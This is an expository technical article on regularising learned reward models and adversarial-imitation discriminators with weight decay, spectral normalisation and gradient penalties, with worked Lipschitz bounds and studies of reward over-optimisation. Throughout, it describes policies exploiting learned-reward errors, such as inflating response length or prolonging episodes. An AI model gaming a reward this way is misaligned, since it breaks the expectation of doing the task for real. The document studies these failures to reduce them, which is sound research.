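# Weight decay and spectral normalisation as regularisers for learned reward models and discriminators

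## Learned rewards and how policies exploit them

Weight decay and spectral normalisation are regularisers, which restrict a neural network to discourage it from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Weight decay shrinks every weight (every adjustable number in the network) towards zero by a small fraction at each training step. Spectral normalisation divides each matrix of weights by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Both are common throughout machine learning, but they have a more specific use in networks whose output serves as the reward for training another system. That system can score highly by exploiting the network's mistakes, so people regularise the network partly in the hope of leaving fewer mistakes to exploit.

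Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy is now usually a neural network. After each action, the situation changes and a reward function returns a number. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high return, meaning a high sum of later rewards, become more probable. The reward function is the only part of this process that specifies what the designers want. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives scrambling an egg as a harder case, because it is unclear how to write that goal as a function of a robot's sensor readings.

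A learned reward is a function that designers fit to human data and then use as the reward for training. It stands in for the true reward, the objective they care about. In experiments, the true reward is often available, for instance as the built-in score of a simulated task, and the experimenters use it only for evaluation.

### Rewards from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. They then trained a reward model, a network that gives behaviour a numerical score, to predict the answers. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the model's total score on clip $\sigma$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first clip:

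$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}$$

A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of preference and a lead of three points gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. With $p$ for the probability that the model gives to the first clip, training minimises the cross-entropy loss,

$$-\sum \big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

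where the sum runs over all comparisons, and $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and ½ if they called it a tie. If the model gave 73% to the clip that the person chose, the comparison costs 0.31. If it gave that clip 27%, the cost is 1.31.

The probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. The loss also constrains the scores only on the clips that people compared, and the reward model extrapolates to all other clips.

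On a set of simulated robotics tasks, policies trained on a reward learned from 700 human comparisons of clips per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. Language-model developers use the same formula, but compare two responses to a prompt instead of two clips.

### Rewards from demonstrations

The other route starts from recordings of an expert doing the task. In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator (a classifier that tells expert behaviour from the policy's) supplies the reward, and it trains in alternation with the policy. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the loop, which runs as follows:

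1. Run the current policy and record the situations it meets and the actions it takes.
2. Label the expert's situation-action pairs 1 and the policy's pairs 0, and train the discriminator to output $D$, the probability that a pair is the expert's. The loss is $-\log D$ on an expert pair and $-\log(1-D)$ on a policy pair.
3. Hold the discriminator fixed, convert $D$ into a reward, and improve the policy by reinforcement learning.
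4. Go back to step 1.

In Santana's illustration, the discriminator first gives the policy's behaviour a score of 0.3. A policy update raises the score to 0.7, and retraining the discriminator on the new behaviour lowers it to 0.5. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference behaviour.

Two formulas for step 3 dominate. The original algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses $-\log(1-D)$. A successor, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is simply the discriminator's raw output before the final squashing into a probability. (Anyone checking the literature should watch the labels: as Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, warn, some papers, GAIL's included, let $D$ stand for the probability that the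 behaviour is *not* the expert's.) With natural logarithms the two rewards come out like this:

| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

The sign of the reward can affect whether a policy prolongs an episode or cuts it short. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, consider a task with two rooms and a goal, where the expert walks from room one to room two and then to the goal. A policy that goes back to room one once before finishing takes two extra steps. Under $-\log(1-D)$, with an ideal discriminator and a discount of 0.99 per step, the detour has a return of about 2.44, compared with about 1.78 for the expert's route. Because this reward is never negative, a policy can increase its return by taking extra steps. The AIRL formula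 has the opposite problem early in training, when $D$ is low nearly everywhere and most rewards are negative, so policies often learn to end the episode quickly.

The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, whatever the discriminator's weights, so regularising the discriminator cannot remove the bias towards long episodes. This bias can also make a bad discriminator look good. If the task is to stay upright, a policy may do well under almost any positive reward, and Kostrikov and colleagues warn against crediting the learned reward for that.

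### Why optimisation is a harder test than prediction

The usual check on a reward model is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons that it orders correctly. Those comparisons come from the same source as the training data, but a policy's behaviour during training does not. Training moves the policy towards behaviour that scores highly, whether because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

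Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest version. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then among behaviours with a given learned reward, the expected true reward rises by only a fraction of each extra point, namely

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

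If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. This is disappointing but harmless, since more optimisation still increases the true reward.

What they measured was worse. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the true reward, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. As a language model optimised one of the smaller models, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve fitted

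$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. This peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and declines from there. Independent noise of the kind above cannot produce a decline. Gao and colleagues put it down mainly to distribution shift, the gap between the behaviour that the reward model trained on and the behaviour that the policy now produces. Their example is length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and go on doing so long after extra words have stopped helping.

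The same problem occurs in robot learning, where human labels often cover only a fraction of the states a robot can reach, and the fitted reward can vastly overestimate the true one across the rest (Xu and Denil, 2019, *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*). Errors in the reward do harm when they are largest and most positive where optimisation leads the policy. A reward that is too high by the same constant everywhere still ranks behaviour perfectly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes.

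Held-out performance may still help predict how well a reward model withstands optimisation. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal held-out loss would withstand it equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak support for this. If this holds in general, a regulariser that improves prediction should also reduce exploitation. But they varied model size and data, and limiting the size of the weights could change how a model extrapolates without changing its held-out loss.

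### Three failures that look alike from outside

Training on a learned reward can fail in at least three ways, and a regulariser might help with one but not the others.

**The discriminator separates expert and policy samples too easily.** Given images, it may tell them apart by the lighting and ignore the behaviour. $D$ is then near zero for everything the policy does, and so is the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which leaves the policy no signal to improve on. Xu and Denil describe this as the opposite of exploitation, because the learned reward is too low everywhere rather than too high somewhere. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites a related result for reward models, that a reward with little variance across the policy's outputs gives policy-gradient training (the family of methods most used here) a nearly flat objective. Detecting the problem requires measuring both the discriminator's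 accuracy on held-out expert and policy samples and the spread of its reward over the policy's own behaviour. High accuracy alone doesn't indicate a problem, because early in training the policy really does behave differently from the expert.

Training is unstable because each discriminator update changes the reward that the policy is trying to maximise. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) tests for this by freezing the policy, continuing to train the discriminator, and tracking the reward for the policy's fixed behaviour. Any large swings in that reward had to come from the discriminator. Differences between runs that vary only in random seed are a cruder sign of instability.

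A policy **over-optimises** when further training raises the learned reward while the true reward stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word more strictly, only where more learned reward means strictly less true reward. Detecting over-optimisation requires recording both rewards throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a clear case in a language model answering medical questions, although the reward came from written grading criteria rather than a trained reward model. The training score and an independent gold score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The training score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the model was worse than it had been at step 240.

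Most experiments on regularisers report only the true return, often only at the end of training. A low final return can come from a policy that never got a useful signal, one whose performance was unstable, or one that peaked partway through training and then declined. A regulariser that raises the final return may have fixed any of these problems. Orsini and colleagues average the true return over ten evaluations during training, which favours fast learning but leaves the same ambiguity because the learned reward is still not reported.

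In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to imitate a larger one, using a discriminator as the reward. When they skipped the small model's preliminary round of plain imitation, its final score fell from 50.8 to 49.7. They attribute the drop to a discriminator that could tell the two models apart too easily at the start. This is plausible, but other explanations could also account for a lower final score.

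### Frozen and retrained rewards

A discriminator keeps retraining on the policy's latest behaviour, while a reward model often trains once and then stays frozen as the policy optimises against it. When a policy finds behaviour that a discriminator overrates, the next round of training labels that behaviour as the policy's and lowers its score. A frozen reward model keeps scoring such behaviour too highly, so the policy can keep exploiting the error.

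Chi and colleagues compared training a small model against a frozen discriminator with training it against one they kept retraining. With the frozen discriminator, the small model was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments) after about 300 training steps, far from the larger model's style. With the retrained discriminator, they saw no such drift over thousands of steps.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, ran a similar comparison with a discriminator given only eight features of each response, including length. With the discriminator frozen, the policy's average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, against 532 in the demonstrations. The chance that a random expert response outscored a random policy response fell to 0.076, so the discriminator usually rated the policy's responses as more expert-like than the expert's.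 Retraining the discriminator kept length near 648 tokens and that chance near 0.54. An AI judge preferred the policy trained with the retrained discriminator to the original model in 85.8% of decided cases, compared with 58.1% for the policy trained with the frozen one. When they removed length from the features, the gap nearly vanished (84.6% against 83.7%), so retraining helped mainly by stopping the policy from exploiting length.

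Reward models can be refreshed too, but this requires new human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. When they used only early ones, a policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained a language reward model over four rounds. Over-optimisation decreased, mostly in the first three rounds, but a little remained in every variant they tried.

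Continual retraining also has drawbacks. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports that the shifting reward destabilises the policy, so it does not update the discriminator until the policy has started scoring well against it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) lists discriminator forgetting and cycling, where the policy rotates through old behaviours, among the common failures of adversarial training, and mixes past samples into the discriminator's data to reduce them.

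Retraining the discriminator also makes over-optimisation harder to detect in adversarial imitation. Because the reward function changes during training, a flat learned-reward curve could mean that the policy has stopped improving or that the policy and discriminator are improving together. To tell which, an experimenter would have to save old discriminators, score later behaviour with them, and compare those scores with the true return.

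## What limits on weight size can and cannot guarantee

Limits on weight size make some reward functions unavailable or unlikely before the policy starts to exploit them, whereas retraining a discriminator corrects errors after the policy has found them. How much these limits help depends on what the method limits, which differs between weight decay, spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty.

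### Weight decay and the L2 penalty

An L2 penalty adds the sum of squared weights to the training loss. With $\theta$ for the weights and $f(\theta)$ for the original loss, the new loss is

$$f(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

where the decay coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty contributes $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is

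$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta(\nabla f + \lambda\theta) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\nabla f.$$

Weight decay shrinks each weight by the fraction $\eta\lambda$ at every step, before the usual update. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the fraction is one part in 100,000, so a weight whose loss gradient is zero takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

Most networks now train with Adam or one of its descendants, and there the equivalence fails. Adam tracks a running average $\hat m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of its square. It then moves the weight by $\eta\,\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The division makes weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. An L2 penalty passes through the same division, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov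 and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no L2 coefficient reproduces weight decay when an algorithm rescales different weights by different amounts. Their alternative, AdamW, keeps the shrinkage outside the division:

$$W \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)W - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

If two weights both equal 1 and have typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, then with the same $\eta$ and $\lambda$ as before, AdamW shrinks each by 0.00001 per step. Adam with an L2 penalty shrinks the first by 0.000001 and the second by 0.0001. The two methods differ most for a weight that gets no gradient from the loss, for instance because its input is always zero on the training data. The penalty is then the whole gradient, so Adam's division by the gradient's typical size cancels $\lambda$, and the weight moves toward zero at close to the full learning rate. It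 halves in under 1,000 steps, compared with 69,000 under AdamW.

On image classification, Loshchilov and Hutter found that AdamW cut test error by about 15% relative to Adam with an L2 penalty. They also warn that common software libraries implemented the L2 penalty under the name "weight decay", so a paper that reports Adam with a weight decay of 0.01 may have used either method. Momentum alone is enough to make an L2 penalty and weight decay differ, according to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025). The same coefficient can therefore produce quite different weights under the two methods. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) calculates that the size at which weights settle depends on gradient size under Adam with L2, but not under AdamW.

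### From weight size to steepness

For a policy exploring unfamiliar behaviour, what matters is how fast the learned reward can change away from the training data. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest $K$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le K\,\|x-y\|$$

for every pair of inputs. For a function of one variable, it is the steepest slope.

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ has a Lipschitz constant equal to the spectral norm $\sigma(W)$. This is the largest singular value, the singular values being the factors by which $W$ stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions. Between layers, most networks apply a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and never moves two inputs further apart. The stretching factors therefore multiply at worst:

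$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \prod_l \sigma(W_l)$$

A two-layer ReLU network with $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, $W_2 = (2,0)$ and no biases computes $2\max(3x_1,0) = 6\max(x_1,0)$. The spectral norms are 3 and 2, so the bound on its Lipschitz constant is $3 \times 2 = 6$, which the network attains. Dividing each matrix by its norm gives $\mathrm{diag}(1,\tfrac13)$ and $(1,0)$. The network then computes $\max(x_1,0)$, and the bound is 1.

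The product can also be well above the true Lipschitz constant. With $W_2 = (0,2)$ instead, the original network computes $2\max(x_2,0)$, which has a true constant of 2, but the bound is still 6. Normalising gives $\tfrac13\max(x_2,0)$, which is three times flatter than a Lipschitz limit of 1 requires.

Weight decay acts on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of squared *singular values*, so it depends on every direction, not just the most stretched one. The 100×100 identity matrix, which stretches nothing, has a Frobenius norm of 10, and so does a 100×100 matrix that stretches one direction tenfold and has zeros for its other singular values. An L2 penalty is therefore the same for both. Since the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, strong enough decay does limit steepness, but it does so by shrinking all directions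 in proportion.

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, argue that limiting the Frobenius norm favours matrices that concentrate the norm in a single direction, because these respond most strongly. A discriminator built from such matrices separates real from generated images by only a few features. Their argument concerns methods that fix the norm, but an L2 penalty should create a weaker version of the same incentive. That would be a drawback in a learned reward, because a policy would only have to match those few features to score well.

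The Frobenius and spectral norms are equal in the last layer of a reward network. That layer has a single output, so its weights form a single row, and both norms of a row equal its Euclidean length. Weight decay on that layer therefore limits the same quantity as spectral normalisation would.

Weight decay can cap the spectral norm of every layer if the optimiser limits the spectral norm of each update. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, keeps it to at most the learning rate $\eta$. With decay coefficient $\lambda$, a matrix of norm $w$ stops growing when $w = (1-\eta\lambda)w + \eta$, which gives $w = 1/\lambda$, as Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They offer no such guarantee for AdamW, because the spectral norm of its updates can vary. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies the caps across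 layers to bound the whole network, but this bound is loose at ordinary settings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical $\lambda$ for language models, which allows a norm of 10 per layer and a product of 10,000 after four layers.

### Spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty

Spectral normalisation uses $W/\sigma(W)$ in place of $W$ whenever the network computes an output. The training algorithm still stores and updates the unnormalised $W$. Computing $\sigma(W)$ exactly at every step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate it by power iteration:

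1. Give each matrix a vector $u$, random at the start.
2. Compute $W^\top u$ and scale it to length one. Call the result $v$.
3. Compute $Wv$ and scale it to length one. This is the new $u$.
4. Take $u^\top W v$ as the estimate of $\sigma(W)$, update the weights, and keep $u$ for the next step.

Each multiplication stretches one direction more than the rest, so $u$ and $v$ turn towards it. For $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, whose spectral norm is 3, starting from a vector with equal components gives an estimate of 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. Weights change little from one training step to the next, so one round per step is enough.

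In practice, spectral normalisation makes a network only approximately 1-Lipschitz. Its estimate of a weight matrix's norm can only be too low, so the normalised matrix may stretch its input by a factor of slightly more than one. Most layers in Miyato and colleagues' discriminator stayed within 0.05 of the target norm of one, although two were off by more than 0.1 early in training. For convolutional layers, they flatten the weights into an ordinary matrix, whose norm matches the layer's true stretch only up to a constant factor.

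*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a gentler method that adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l \sigma(W_l)^2$ to the loss. This penalty discourages large spectral norms without fixing them at a particular value.

The gradient penalty ignores the weights and measures the steepness of the discriminator directly, at a sample of inputs:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[(\|\nabla_x D(x)\| - k)^2\right]$$

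The target $k$ is usually 1, and the inputs $x$ usually lie on straight lines between expert samples and policy samples. Because the term is squared, it also steepens the discriminator wherever the slope is below $k$. A one-sided version, which replaces the bracket with $\max(0, \|\nabla_x D(x)\| - k)$, penalises only slopes above $k$.

Penalising the function's measured slope avoids the slack in the product bound, but it limits the slope only near the sampled inputs. Miyato and colleagues count this as a weakness because the sampled region shifts during training. The penalty also requires an additional forward and backward pass. I expect the limited coverage to matter less in adversarial imitation, where each round of retraining samples the policy's latest behaviour, than for a frozen reward model. Once the policy leaves the region where the penalty applied, nothing limits the frozen model's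 slope, whereas a spectrally normalised network keeps its bound everywhere.

### How far errors can grow away from the data

Suppose the true reward $R$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the learned reward $\hat R$ has constant $\hat L$. Let $x_0$ be a training point where the learned reward is wrong by $e$, and let $x$ be a new point at distance $d$. Going from $\hat R(x)$ to $R(x)$ by way of $x_0$ gives

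$$|\hat R(x) - R(x)| \le |\hat R(x) - \hat R(x_0)| + |\hat R(x_0) - R(x_0)| + |R(x_0) - R(x)|,$$

and so

$$|\hat R(x) - R(x)| \le e + (\hat L + L)\,d.$$

If the error is 0.1, the distance is 2 and $\hat L = L = 1$, the new error is at most 4.1. If the learned reward instead has $\hat L = 6$, like the unnormalised network above, the limit is 14.1. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) uses the same argument to keep policies near recorded data, but replaces $\hat L + L$ with the Lipschitz constant of the error itself. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) calls the nearest-point version trivial and tightens it by following the error through the network layer by layer.

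This inequality is the main theoretical reason to expect weight limits to reduce over-optimisation, but its guarantee is weak when $L$ is large. $L$ is a property of the task, so no regulariser can lower it. If a slightly misplaced foot makes a robot fall, for example, the true reward changes abruptly and $L$ is very large, so reducing $\hat L$ from 6 to 1 hardly affects the sum.

Flattening the learned reward can also increase $e$. If two training points at distance 1 have true rewards of 0 and 5, a 1-Lipschitz learned reward can differ by at most 1 between them, so it must be wrong by at least 2 at one of them.

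Where there is plenty of data, ordinary training already discourages excess steepness. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a lower bound on what that steepness costs. Suppose a reward model separates some pairs of responses by at least $K$ points, although they lie within distance $\delta$ of each other and their true rewards can differ by no more than $L\delta < K$. If such pairs make up a share $P$ of the comparisons, the model's average loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

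$$2\,\big(p(K) - p(L\delta)\big)^2 P, \qquad p(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With $L = \delta = 1$, $K = 3$ and $P = 10\%$, the excess is only about 0.01, but training would still tend to remove it given enough comparisons. A regulariser helps more where comparisons are sparse or missing.

### A smooth reward can point the wrong way

Suppose the true reward is $-|x|$, which is highest at $x = 0$, and all the data have $x > 0$. The learned reward $-x$ then fits perfectly. It is 1-Lipschitz, exactly as steep as the true reward, and no held-out comparison from the same source would reveal a problem. A policy that maximises it moves to ever more negative $x$. At $x = -5$ the learned reward is 5 and the true reward is −5. The extrapolation bound still holds, since with training points arbitrarily close to zero it allows an error of $(1+1)\times 5 = 10$, which is the error that occurs.

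The example simplifies a failure reported in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), where a simulated feeding robot's learned reward used the signed distance from spoon to mouth. More data of the same kind would not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit demonstrations or comparisons equally well even with unlimited data.

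A regulariser can still influence which of those functions the network learns. Suppose the reward network has two ReLU units, one active for positive $x$ and the other for negative $x$. The data train only the first unit, so the network's initial slope for negative $x$ comes from its random starting weights. Weight decay gradually removes that slope, and the learned reward approaches $-\max(x,0)$, which is flat for negative $x$. A policy then gains no reward by moving further left, but it also gains none by returning to $x=0$, since $x=-5$ scores just as well.

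The improvement is real, but it depends on the model's architecture and on long training. A linear reward model has the same slope on both sides, so decay can only make the line shallower. Even in the two-unit network, AdamW with the earlier settings would need about 35,000 steps to halve the leftover slope (the product of two decaying weights), and a reward model may finish training long before that.

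### From a smooth reward to a smooth value function

A smoother reward may help training even when it is no more accurate. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate a value function $Q(s,a)$, the discounted sum of rewards that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Sharp peaks in the reward can produce sharp peaks in $Q$, which are hard for a network to fit and easy for a policy to exploit.

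Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set out to bound the slope of $Q$. They assume that the environment and the policy are both deterministic and differentiable, and that the reward is $\delta$-Lipschitz in state and action together. Let $A$ be the most that a small change in state and action can be magnified in the next state, $B$ the most that the policy can magnify a change in state, and $\gamma$ the discount per step. (Both are Frobenius norms of derivatives.) Their result for an endless episode is

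$$\mathrm{Lip}(Q) \le \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2 C}}, \qquad C = A^2\max(1,B^2), \quad \gamma^2 C < 1.$$

For an episode with $n$ steps left, they give $\delta\sqrt{(1-(\gamma^2C)^n)/(1-\gamma^2C)}$.

These constants are too small. Suppose the state never changes, the policy always takes the same action, and the reward is $\delta s$. Then $A = 1$, $B = 0$, and the slope of $Q$ is $\delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $100\delta$, but the published formula gives only about $7\delta$. The proof adds the squares of successive terms instead of squaring their sum.

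The argument is easy to repair. A small change now alters the next state and action by a factor of at most $q = A\sqrt{1+B^2}$, and those $k$ steps later by at most $q^k$. Adding up the discounted effects gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}(Q) \le \delta\sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma q)^k = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma q}, \qquad \gamma q < 1,$$

which matches the example exactly.

The qualitative conclusion still holds, including the effect that Blondé and colleagues call compounding variations. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A = 1$ still, the bound is about $198\delta$ if $B = 0.1$. If $B = 0.2$, then $\gamma q$ exceeds 1, so there is no bound for an endless episode, and the bound for 1,000 steps is about 1.5 million times $\delta$. A smooth reward guarantees a usefully smooth value function only when the environment and the policy do not magnify small differences much. It also does not guarantee that the reward is right.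 For example, the misleading reward $-x$ meets the condition with $\delta = 1$.

There is a further gap between the theorem and the method. Blondé and colleagues' gradient penalty limits the slope of $D$, the discriminator's probability, while the policy receives a reward computed from $D$. If $D$ has a slope of at most 1, the reward can be this steep:

| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
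|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 100 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.11 | 11.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

They argue that GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is safe in practice because $D$ starts near 0 on the policy's behaviour and ideally rises to about 0.5. The alternative, $\log D$, is steepest at the start of training, when a smooth signal matters most for the policy. Spectral normalisation avoids this problem if it covers every layer up to the discriminator's raw output $z$. AIRL's reward is $z$ itself and GAIL's is $\log(1+e^z)$, whose slope in $z$ never exceeds 1, so both are 1-Lipschitz whatever the value of $D$.

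### When normalising only rescales the reward

For any positive $c$, $\max(cz,0) = c\max(z,0)$, so dividing one layer's weights by $c$ in a ReLU network without biases divides the output by $c$. Normalising every layer of a trained reward network therefore only divides the reward by the product of the layers' spectral norms. In the earlier example, $6\max(x_1,0)$ became $\max(x_1,0)$. Every return is a sixth of what it was, but the ranking of behaviours is unchanged, so the best policy is the same and still exploits any reward errors it exploited before.

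Many training pipelines also standardise rewards by dividing them by their standard deviation, which cancels the factor of six completely.

The scale does matter under a KL penalty, a charge on the policy for moving away from a reference policy. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat R]}{c} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \frac1c\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat R] - c\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

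Dividing the reward by 6 with $\beta = 0.1$ is the same as keeping the reward and setting $\beta = 0.6$. The policy stays closer to its starting point and may over-optimise less, but raising $\beta$ would have the same effect. Before crediting the regulariser, researchers should therefore compare policies at equal KL divergence or retune $\beta$ for each reward model.

GAIL's reward is an exception, because $\log(1+e^z)$ does not scale in proportion to $z$. A two-step behaviour with raw outputs of 6 and −6 earns a total reward of 6.0, more than the 4.3 earned by one with outputs of 2 and 2. Dividing the raw outputs by 6 reverses the ranking, with totals of 1.63 and 1.75. With biases the equivalence is also inexact, unless one rescales the later biases to match, as Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) show in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

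The argument so far applies to weights that have stopped changing. Normalising *during* training can produce a different function, because the loss depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose nearly all comparisons favour higher $x_1$, but one is mislabelled, and its two clips differ by only 0.1 in $x_2$. An unconstrained network can fit the mistake with a slope of 30 along $x_2$, which gives the wrong clip a lead of 3 and cuts the loss on that comparison from 0.69 to 0.05. Dividing the finished network's scores by 30 would shrink every slope equally, so the spurious slope would be just as dominant.

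A network that stays 1-Lipschitz throughout training can score the wrong clip at most 0.1 higher than the right one, which reduces the loss only to 0.64. Any slope along $x_2$ also leaves less slope available along $x_1$, where it would improve the fit to all the other comparisons. The network therefore gains almost nothing by fitting the wrong label.

The same limit reduces overconfidence in a discriminator. If an expert sample and a policy sample are 0.5 apart, the raw outputs of a 1-Lipschitz discriminator can differ by at most 0.5. If those outputs are 0.5 apart and centred on zero, $D$ is 0.56 for the expert and 0.44 for the policy, and GAIL's reward is 0.83 and 0.58. An unconstrained discriminator could push the policy's reward to nearly zero everywhere.

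Both benefits depend on the network being unable to rescale its output freely. Miyato and colleagues also tried adding a trainable multiplier to each normalised layer, and found it useful. In a ReLU network without biases, one such multiplier lets the normalised network represent every function that the unnormalised network could, so any remaining advantage must come from how training proceeds.

### Spectral normalisation as a change to the optimiser

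Gogianu and colleagues tested this possibility on value networks for Atari games. They normalised only the second-to-last layer of a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that learns $Q$ and picks the action with the highest value. Across 54 games, the median score rose from 119% to 178% of human performance. The median for C51, a stronger algorithm, rose from 182% to 248%, above the 227% reported for Rainbow, which combines C51 with several other improvements. Normalising too many layers made performance worse.

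If smoothness explained the gains, the better networks should have been smoother. Gogianu and colleagues trained 2,400 agents on simplified versions of the games and recorded the steepest slope each value network reached over 100,000 game steps. Normalised networks were often no smoother than the others, and sometimes less smooth. The link between smoothness and score was strong in Space Invaders but absent in Breakout. A carefully tuned gradient penalty, which targets smoothness directly, at best made no difference.

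They then removed the normalisation and kept only its effect on the size of updates. Let $\rho$ be the product of the relevant spectral norms. Dividing every gradient by $\rho$ before passing it to Adam changes the step to roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m/\rho}{\sqrt{\hat v}/\rho + \epsilon} = \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \rho\,\epsilon}.$$

As the weights grow during training, $\rho\epsilon$ grows too, and the steps get smaller. Shrinking the steps this way places no limit on the function the network represents, yet it recovered the gains from spectral normalisation. It even worked when $\rho$ covered all the hidden layers, where spectral normalisation failed to train.

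The size of this effect depends on $\epsilon$. If $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are both 0.001 and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, raising $\rho$ from 1 to 50 cuts the step from 0.91η to 0.17η. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, Adam's usual default, the step barely changes. Deep reinforcement learning often uses a larger $\epsilon$, so the explanation may not apply to a discriminator trained with default settings.

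These were value networks trained on true rewards, so the results don't measure exploitation of a learned reward. They do show that spectral normalisation can raise scores for reasons unrelated to smoothness. This matters for a frozen reward model because the policy is trained only against the finished function. Better-sized updates might help that function fit the data, but they would not bound its errors outside the data. Applying the same gradient rescaling to a discriminator, without the normalisation, would help to show whether normalisation works through smoothness or through update size.

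### Lipschitz limits in transformers

Language-model reward models are usually transformers, for which even a modest Lipschitz bound is hard to achieve. Standard self-attention, which lets each token draw on the others, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. To obtain a bound, Newhouse and colleagues rescaled self-attention, averaged each layer's output with its input instead of adding the two, removed layer normalisation, and constrained the weight matrices after every training step.

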